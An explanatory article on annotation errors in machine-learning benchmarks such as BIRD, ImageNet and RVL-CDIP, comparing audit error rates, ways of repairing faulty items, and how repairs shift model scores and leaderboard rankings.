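Audits of BIRD's development set have reported error rates of 6.91%, 34%, 50.1% and 52.8%. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reported the lowest rate, and *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* reported the highest.

| Audit | Questions | Faulty | What counted as a fault | Who reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | all 1,534 | 106 (6.91%) | query doesn't match the question, and nobody had reported it | GPT-4o, then people checked its flags |
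| Zhou and colleagues | random 200 | 68 (34%) | wrong query, ambiguous question, bad data or hint | two PhD students, with two professors to settle disputes |
| Yang and colleagues | all 1,534 | 768 (50.1%) | query could be wrong on some possible data | four students, after a program suggested corrections |
| *Pervasive Annotation Errors* | 498 in Mini-Dev | 263 (52.8%) | wrong query or hint, or ambiguous question | an AI agent, then people checked its flags and looked for similar faults |

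Different questions can't be the main reason the audits disagree, because their samples overlap heavily. Two audits cover the whole development set, and the other two use parts of it. BIRD's makers chose the Mini-Dev questions, so the error rate there may not hold for the rest of the set, but *Pervasive Annotation Errors* also checked a random 100 questions from the full set and had to correct 48. SQL experts at the company Arcwise had earlier found 161 faults, or 32%, in the same 498 Mini-Dev questions.

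The 6.91% is a minimum, and a low one, because people checked only the queries that GPT-4o rejected. GPT-4o read each query with its question and a description of the database. One query it rejected returns superhero names when the question asks for the full names of blue-eyed superheroes. But GPT-4o seems to have passed most of the faulty queries. *Pervasive Annotation Errors* lists 33 of its corrected questions by number, and only 8 of those are on Liu and colleagues' list. On Spider, a similar but older benchmark, the GPT-4o method found faults in 1.55% of the development set, while Zhou and colleagues estimate 27%.

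The gap between 34% and 50.1% is harder to explain. If half of the development set were faulty by Zhou and colleagues' standard, their random sample of 200 questions would have contained about 100 faulty ones, and almost never fewer than 80. They found 68, so the two teams must have judged some of the same questions differently.

Yang and colleagues wanted each query to be right on any data the database might hold. Their main example, from Spider, asks for the name of each aircraft and the number of flights it has completed. The reference query leaves out aircraft with no flights. If every aircraft in the database has flown, the result is still correct, so a reviewer who runs the query will see nothing wrong. This standard probably explains part of the gap. It is also sensible, since a model may pass or fail only because of which rows the database happens to contain.

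Differences in how the questions were reviewed may also explain some of the gap. The four students spent 80 hours on the 1,534 questions, or about three minutes each, and worked from a program's suggested corrections. On a sample from the training set, that program had wrongly flagged 12% of the correct questions, so it may have led the students to see faults that weren't there. The two PhD students on Zhou and colleagues' team worked separately and agreed on 86% of a larger set that included the 200 (a kappa of 0.73). Their list of faults was broader in one way, because it included ambiguous questions, but Yang and colleagues found these in only about 2% of the set. The published figures don't separate the effect of the stricter standard from that of the reviewing.

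Ambiguity affects the 52.8% figure more. Of the 263 faulty questions, 78 are ambiguous, and some of those have other faults too. Excluding all 78 leaves 185, or 37% of all the questions checked. This is close to the rates Zhou and colleagues found, although they counted some ambiguous questions.

The overlap between two audits of Mini-Dev gives another estimate of the total. The AI agent's confirmed findings covered 228 questions, including 138 of Arcwise's 161, or 86%. If the agent caught the same share of all the faults, the total is 228 / 0.857 = 266, close to the final count of 263 in *Pervasive Annotation Errors*. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many turn up in the next catch. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but both tend to find the easy faults and miss the hard ones, so the estimate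 is usually too low.

Together, the audits suggest that at least a third of BIRD's development questions are faulty. The figure is about half if the queries must also work on data that the benchmark doesn't contain, or if every question with an unclear output format counts as faulty. BIRD's makers published a reviewed version in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 faults that Zhou and colleagues had found were unchanged.

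### Planning an audit on a budget

Suppose the shop can pay for 100 hours of review on the 2,000-item benchmark, and a careful review takes ten minutes. That is enough time for 600 reviews.

1. Write down what counts as a fault, including whether a query or key that happens to work on the current data can be faulty. Have reviewers record the kind of fault, so that the rate can be given with and without ambiguous items.
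2. Work out the sample a plain random audit would need, which is 3.84 × rate × (1 − rate) / margin². With an expected rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points, that is 456 items. A margin of 1 point would take 1,824.
3. If a screen is available and its flags would use up no more than about half of the reviews, review all of them. If there are more, review a random sample of the flags.
4. Spend most of the remaining reviews on random unflagged items, spread across the subjects, with one reviewer per item.
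5. Have a second reviewer, who hasn't seen the first verdict, judge every item reported as faulty and a random 50 of the unflagged items that the first reviewer passed.

With the 200 flags from the earlier example, the shop could review 240 unflagged items. It would need about 107 second reviews for the reported faults, leaving enough reviews for the 50 passed items. The margin would be about 1.6 points. If the shop gave every item two reviewers, the sample would include only 100 unflagged items and the margin would widen to 2.5 points.

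Second reviews of the 50 passed items show whether one reviewer per item is enough. If the second reviewer finds 2 real faults among them, about 4% of the items that first reviewers pass are faulty. Across the unflagged part of the benchmark, that would add about 70 faults to the 138, far outside the margin of 1.6 points. The shop should then pay for second reviews of the items it has already sampled before it samples any more.

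## Repairing items, and what that does to scores

For each faulty message found in its audit, the shop can correct the key, rewrite the message, accept more than one answer, delete the item, or keep the item and record that its answer is uncertain. Each choice changes what the benchmark measures, and some raise scores even where the original key was right.

### Correcting the key

The message "Can I exchange this for a larger size?" is clear and only its answer key is wrong, so replacing the key is a suitable repair. The item stays in the benchmark and is as hard as before, but the new key can also be wrong, especially if a model proposed it.

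The crowd workers who checked ImageNet's flagged labels for Northcutt and colleagues spent an average of 5 seconds on each image, while experts who later reviewed some of the same images spent 67 seconds. On the images both groups reviewed, the workers chose the classifier's suggestion over the original label 24.7% of the time, and the experts 17.7%. The experts more often decided that neither label fitted (10.6% against 6.4%). So some of the workers' corrections probably replaced one wrong label with another, which raises the score of any model that makes the same predictions as the classifier.

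### Rewriting the input

One question in BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database holds several races of that name, and the question doesn't specify whether to return the driver's name or number. The reference query also sorts lap times as text, so it ranks an eleven-minute lap as faster than a two-minute one because the character "1" sorts before "2".

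*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* repairs this item's question, query and database. The new question covers every year of the race and asks for the driver's number. The new query converts the times to numbers. Because the faulty query gave the right result on the original data, the paper also adds an invented driver with an eleven-minute lap to the database.

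The new question is fairer, but it is also easier in that a system no longer has to guess what the user wanted, as it often must with real users' questions.

Rewriting can also introduce flaws, as Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) found in *BenchMarker*. They had language models check multiple-choice questions against 19 rules that teachers use for writing exams, such as avoiding vague wording and making every wrong option plausible. They then asked three models to correct questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, using a list of the rules each question broke. The share of questions that broke at least two rules fell from 97% to 64–68%, depending on the model. But 56–68% of the revised questions had a flaw that the original didn't have, and only 26–32% had no flaws.

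These are writing flaws, which are usually less serious than wrong keys. Models also did the judging, and the best of them agreed only moderately with human annotators (a kappa of 0.53), so the true rate of new flaws could be quite different. But some new flaws do affect the key. One question in MMLU-Pro, where a language model wrote the extra wrong options, asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", but one of the added options, "does not change", is also correct.

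A rewritten item can read well but no longer test the intended content. Moore and Diana describe a trial in which GPT-4o revised 20 economics questions. Experts judged 17 of the revisions free of flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content. In another study they review, ten outside judges saw no significant overall difference between original and revised exam questions, while the researchers who ran the study preferred the revisions. Moore and Diana recommend keeping both versions and having people judge them without knowing which is which.

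### Accepting more answers

Adding an answer to an item's key can raise scores but never lower them, because every answer that earned a mark before still earns one. It is the right repair when an item has two equally good answers. If the old answer was wrong, the new one should replace it.

Guo compared the two approaches on the half of ImageNet-Hard's images that come from ImageNet, using labels that people had later written from scratch. When he added the new labels and kept the old ones, the score of the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When he accepted only the new labels, on the 87% of images that contain something ImageNet has a label for, the same model's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. It gained credit on 26% of the images it had failed, but lost credit on 13% of the images it had passed, where the old label named something that isn't in the picture. Most of the eight-point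 gain from adding labels came from continuing to give credit for wrong answers.

### Deleting items

Deletion is the quickest repair, and its effect on a score is easy to calculate. If a share d of the items goes, the score changes by

d × (accuracy on the kept items − accuracy on the deleted items)

The Arabic audit in *Jais 3* removed 18.2% of MedAraBench, which raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by 14.27 points. The model had therefore scored 14.27 / 0.182 ≈ 78 points lower on the deleted questions than on the kept ones. For the weakest model, the difference was only 6 points. Part of the difference for the strong models came from how the audit chose questions, because it considered only those that at least one of the strong models had missed.

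On the other benchmarks in that audit, models gained between 1 and just over 3 points on average. Scores fell only on a set of inheritance questions, where three models lost up to 0.62 points. Those models had done better on the deleted questions than on the rest.

Deleting questions also changes the mix of those that remain. Balepur and colleagues tested ten models on twelve benchmarks, then removed every question that broke two or more writing rules, which eliminated all of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. GPT-5's average rose from 87.8% to 95.8%. As a control, they deleted the same number of questions at random, 100 times over, and it rose to 91.6%. Random deletion from the whole pool would have left the average about the same, so the control presumably kept as many questions from each benchmark as the filter did. If so, nearly half of GPT-5's gain came from the change in the mix of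 benchmarks rather than from removing badly written questions.

Keeping only items whose labels are well confirmed can leave very few. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong and kept only the 444 where two separate relabellings agreed that the picture shows the labelled thing and nothing else. Other models scored 44% on these images, compared with 22% on the full 5,735, so the remaining images were still hard.

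### Marking items as uncertain

Keeping a doubtful item and labeling it as uncertain, as HLE-Verified did with 689 questions, loses no information. The benchmark then has two scores, one with the uncertain items and one without. If a leaderboard shows only one, most readers will never learn that the other exists. Developers can also report whichever score is higher, so the maintainers should decide in advance which is the main one.

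### Repairing only what models fail

Many audits start from the answers a model got wrong. Correcting only those items can raise that model's score but never lower it. If a model fails 20 of 200 messages and reviewers find that 8 of those answers were right, its score rises from 90% to 94%. If it also matched a wrong answer key on six of the 180 messages it passed, its true score is 91%, but the reviewers didn't check those messages.

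Ye and colleagues reviewed only rejected answers, and their corrections raised scores by an average of 9.2 points on ST-VQA, 4.9 on TextVQA and 2.4 on DocVQA, three benchmarks of questions about text in images. These increases were much larger than the gaps between the two closest models on each benchmark, which were 1.4, 0.3 and 0.5 points.

Deleting tasks that a model has flagged also tends to raise scores. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks their auditing agent had flagged in five agent benchmarks, the average score rose on all five, including by about 13 points on DABstep, a set of data-analysis tasks. The gains were larger when they also removed tasks with only minor faults. Under their rubric, an expert could still work out what a task with minor faults requires, so part of the extra gain may come from removing tasks that were hard but fair.

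### How wrong keys change a score

Let e be the share of items with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on the sound items, and m the probability that its answer matches a wrong key. The sound items make up a share 1 − e of the benchmark, so

measured accuracy = (1 − e) × a + e × m

If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that gets 98% of the correctly keyed items right and never matches a wrong key scores 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1%. A weaker model that gets 95% of the correctly keyed items right but has memorised the benchmark, and so matches 70% of the wrong keys, scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 93.75% and ranks higher.

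With the faulty items deleted, the two models score 98% and 95%. Correcting the answer keys instead widens the gap, because the weaker model can get at most 30% of the corrected items right, which limits its overall score to 91.75%.

The weaker model comes out ahead whenever its disadvantage on the sound items is smaller than

e / (1 − e) × (difference between the two values of m)

If the two models' rates of matching wrong keys differ by 70 percentage points, wrong keys on 5% of the items can hide a gap of 3.7 points between the models. At 1.42%, the estimated share of wrong keys in MMLU, they can hide 1 point, and if a third of the keys are wrong, they can hide 35 points. If both models match wrong keys equally often, wrong keys make the gap look smaller but never reverse the models' order.

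A model may match a wrong key without having memorised it, either because it makes the same mistake as the annotator or because it has learned the annotators' habits from training data that they labelled in the same way.

### A benchmark where models learned the errors

RVL-CDIP is the standard test for sorting scanned documents into 16 types, such as letter, memo and invoice. Its 400,000 pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven students checked every page over about two years. About 10.5% of the labels were faulty. Of all the pages, 5.2% fitted no category, 3.8% belonged in a different category, and 1.5% fitted the labelled category and at least one other. The share of faulty labels ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters.

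The best reported score is 98.8%, yet 9% of the labels are wrong, even leaving out the pages that fit several categories. If the test pages are typical, the best model must reproduce at least 87% of the wrong labels. Even if it gets every sound page right, the formula gives 0.988 = 0.91 + 0.09 × m, where m is the share of wrong labels it reproduces, so m is 0.87. A classifier that followed the audit's definitions perfectly would score about 91%, roughly what an ordinary image classifier scored in 2017.

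Models can reproduce the errors because the training pages contain them too. Most of the pages that the audit relabelled from "letter" were memos, so a model trained on this data learns to label certain memos as letters. About 35% of the test pages also have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Most pages carry a code stamped on them during the lawsuits, and a program given only features of these codes picks the labelled category 69% of the time.

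RVL-CDIP came without published definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own, and they acknowledge that the line between letters and memos is often unclear. Arguably, the models learned the original convention correctly, in which case a score of 98.8% measures how well a model has learned one archive's way of filing documents.

Larson and Leach also repaired all the defects they found and retrained 13 models, which scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than before. The repairs changed both the training and test data and included removing the duplicates and codes, so the gain can't be attributed to better labels alone.

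### When the order of models changes

| Source | Repair | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | replaced or deleted 5.8% of ImageNet's labels | almost none among 34 models |
| *From Small to Large* | deleted 4.1% of medical questions | one tied pair among 12 models |
| *Jais 3* | deleted 2 to 18% of nine Arabic benchmarks | almost none |
| Ye and colleagues | accepted rejected answers that were right | at most one swap of neighbours among four models |
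| Guo | replaced labels in half of ImageNet-Hard | up to two places in the top ten of 103 models |
| Balepur and colleagues | deleted questions with two or more writing flaws | up to two places among ten models |
| Stanford AI Lab | revised GSM8K, where 88 of 997 questions were invalid | DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second |
| *Pervasive Annotation Errors* | repaired 48 of 100 BIRD questions | up to nine places among 16 systems |

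In the medical audit, every model gained two to three points. Of the 125 deleted questions, 65 were ones that all twelve models had missed. Deleting those 65 can't change the models' ranking, because each model keeps the same number of correct answers out of a smaller total. It accounts for 1.9 points of the best model's gain.

Correcting ImageNet's labels barely changed the ranking of models, because it affected few labels. But the ranking nearly reversed when Northcutt and colleagues compared the models on only the 1,428 relabelled images. NASNet fell from first on the original labels to 29th, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

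Northcutt and colleagues calculated what would happen if mislabeled images were more common by gradually removing correctly labeled ones. The originally mislabeled images made up 2.9% of the corrected set at first. When their share reached about 9%, ResNet-18, which reproduces fewer of the annotators' mistakes, overtook the larger ResNet-50.

The way they chose the images may have contributed to this reversal. They used a ResNet-50 to find the suspect labels and replaced a label only when the workers preferred the ResNet-50's suggestion. This favours ResNet-50, which rose to second on these images, and models that make similar predictions. The reversal is therefore good evidence that models differ in how often they match wrong labels, but weaker evidence that small models are better on noisy data in general.

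The largest changes were on BIRD, where 16 open-source systems answered both the original and the repaired versions of 100 random questions. CHESS rose from seventh to a tie for first as its accuracy went from 62% to 81%, and MAC-SQL rose from 14th to fifth. Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh, and OpenSearch-SQL from second to 11th. On average, a system gained 16.4 correct answers and lost 8.0.

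Some of the changes have a simple cause. On five questions, the annotators' queries mistakenly counted duplicates. CHESS's queries counted each thing only once, so they were marked wrong before the repair. SFT CodeS-15B made the same mistake as the annotators on two of these questions, and lost both marks after the repair.

With only 100 questions, the changes might be mostly luck. The team tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking on the 100 original questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample represented the benchmark fairly well. The rankings before and after the repairs had a correlation of only 0.32. With 16 systems, the 95% interval for that figure is about −0.2 to 0.7, and each question is worth a full percentage point. The repairs very probably changed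 the order, but the systems' exact ranks are unreliable.

The ranking of systems also depended on what was repaired. When people corrected only the queries and left unclear questions as they were, the ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking on fully repaired items. When the team's reviewing agent, which runs on OpenAI's o3, did the same, the correlation was 0.73. The team thinks the agent wrote its queries as if someone had already clarified the questions. The full repairs may give a slight advantage to systems that reason like o3, because the team revised each item for up to three rounds to reach agreement with the agent.

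DeepSeek-R1's rise on GSM8K probably came more from changes to the scorer than from corrections to the answer key. In the first 100 questions, nearly all the faults were in the grading. Strong models get almost everything else right on GSM8K, so losing a few marks to grading errors can put a model near the bottom of the ranking instead of near the top.

Repairing items changes the ranking of models when faults are common and some models match the faulty answer keys much more often than others, or when the models' scores are so close that a handful of items decides their ranks. This is why MMLU-Redux changed the rankings within individual subjects of 100 questions.

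### Releasing a repaired benchmark

A score is hard to interpret unless you know which version of the benchmark produced it. The BIRD team also checked Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder text-to-SQL benchmark, and found faults in 76 (62.8%) of the 121 questions that have public reference queries. They used the August 2025 version, and Spider's makers updated the queries that October, so anyone quoting that error rate or any score on the benchmark now has to say which version it comes from.

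Each item also needs a permanent number. Northcutt and colleagues had trouble publishing corrections for three of their ten datasets, including the IMDB film reviews, because the items have no standard numbering and their order can differ between computers. They had to release their own index files.

With version numbers and item numbers in place, the shop can publish a change log:

| Version | Item | Change | Reason |
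|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 212 | key changed from "yes" to "no" | an exchange is not a refund |
| 1.1 | 870 | deleted | internal memo, not a customer message |
| 1.2 | 212 | none, after a complaint | two reviewers upheld "no" |

The last row is there because someone will raise the same objection again. For BIRD's smaller Mini-Dev set, the team released two repaired versions, one that corrects only the queries and one that also clarifies ambiguous questions. Users can then see which kind of repair caused a change in score.

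Models scored before the repair also need new scores, or the leaderboard will compare results from two different tests. If the repair only changed the keys or the scorer, or deleted items, the models' stored answers can be rescored without running the models again. Xiao and Cai did this after correcting 27 tax answers in RuleArena. Haiku's lead over Google's Gemma shrank from 14 cases to 4, but the order of the three models stayed the same. Rescoring can also lower scores, as it did for two models on another benchmark when Xiao and Cai counted unanswered questions as wrong instead of leaving them out.

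Models have to answer a rewritten question again, and a model tested earlier may no longer be available. Companies also update hosted models without notice, so *From Small to Large* recorded the exact model identifier and time of every request. These problems are a good reason to correct the answer key instead of rewriting the question when either would work.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should describe how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which details the tests require but the tasks don't mention, what the makers did to keep the answers out of training data, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should show a second score for that part. Wang and colleagues also recommend publishing audited scores next to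 the raw ones.

Ganhotra points out that OpenAI twice withdrew its support for a coding benchmark without publishing its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, nobody else can dispute a finding, remove the broken tasks, or rescore a model on the rest.

A fair objection to publishing corrected answers is that they will end up in training data and the next models will memorise them. This matters most for benchmarks whose answers are still private. Their makers could publish each item's number, type of fault and verdict but withhold the corrected answer. The original answers to benchmarks like MMLU have been public for years, so hiding the corrections would mainly help models that memorised the errors.

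Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE, a coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for its previous model. According to Ganhotra, the company disclosed nothing about what the tasks were or how it had checked them. By the formula above, the 4.6-point rise could come from better programming or from a greater tendency to match faulty tests, and outsiders cannot check the items.
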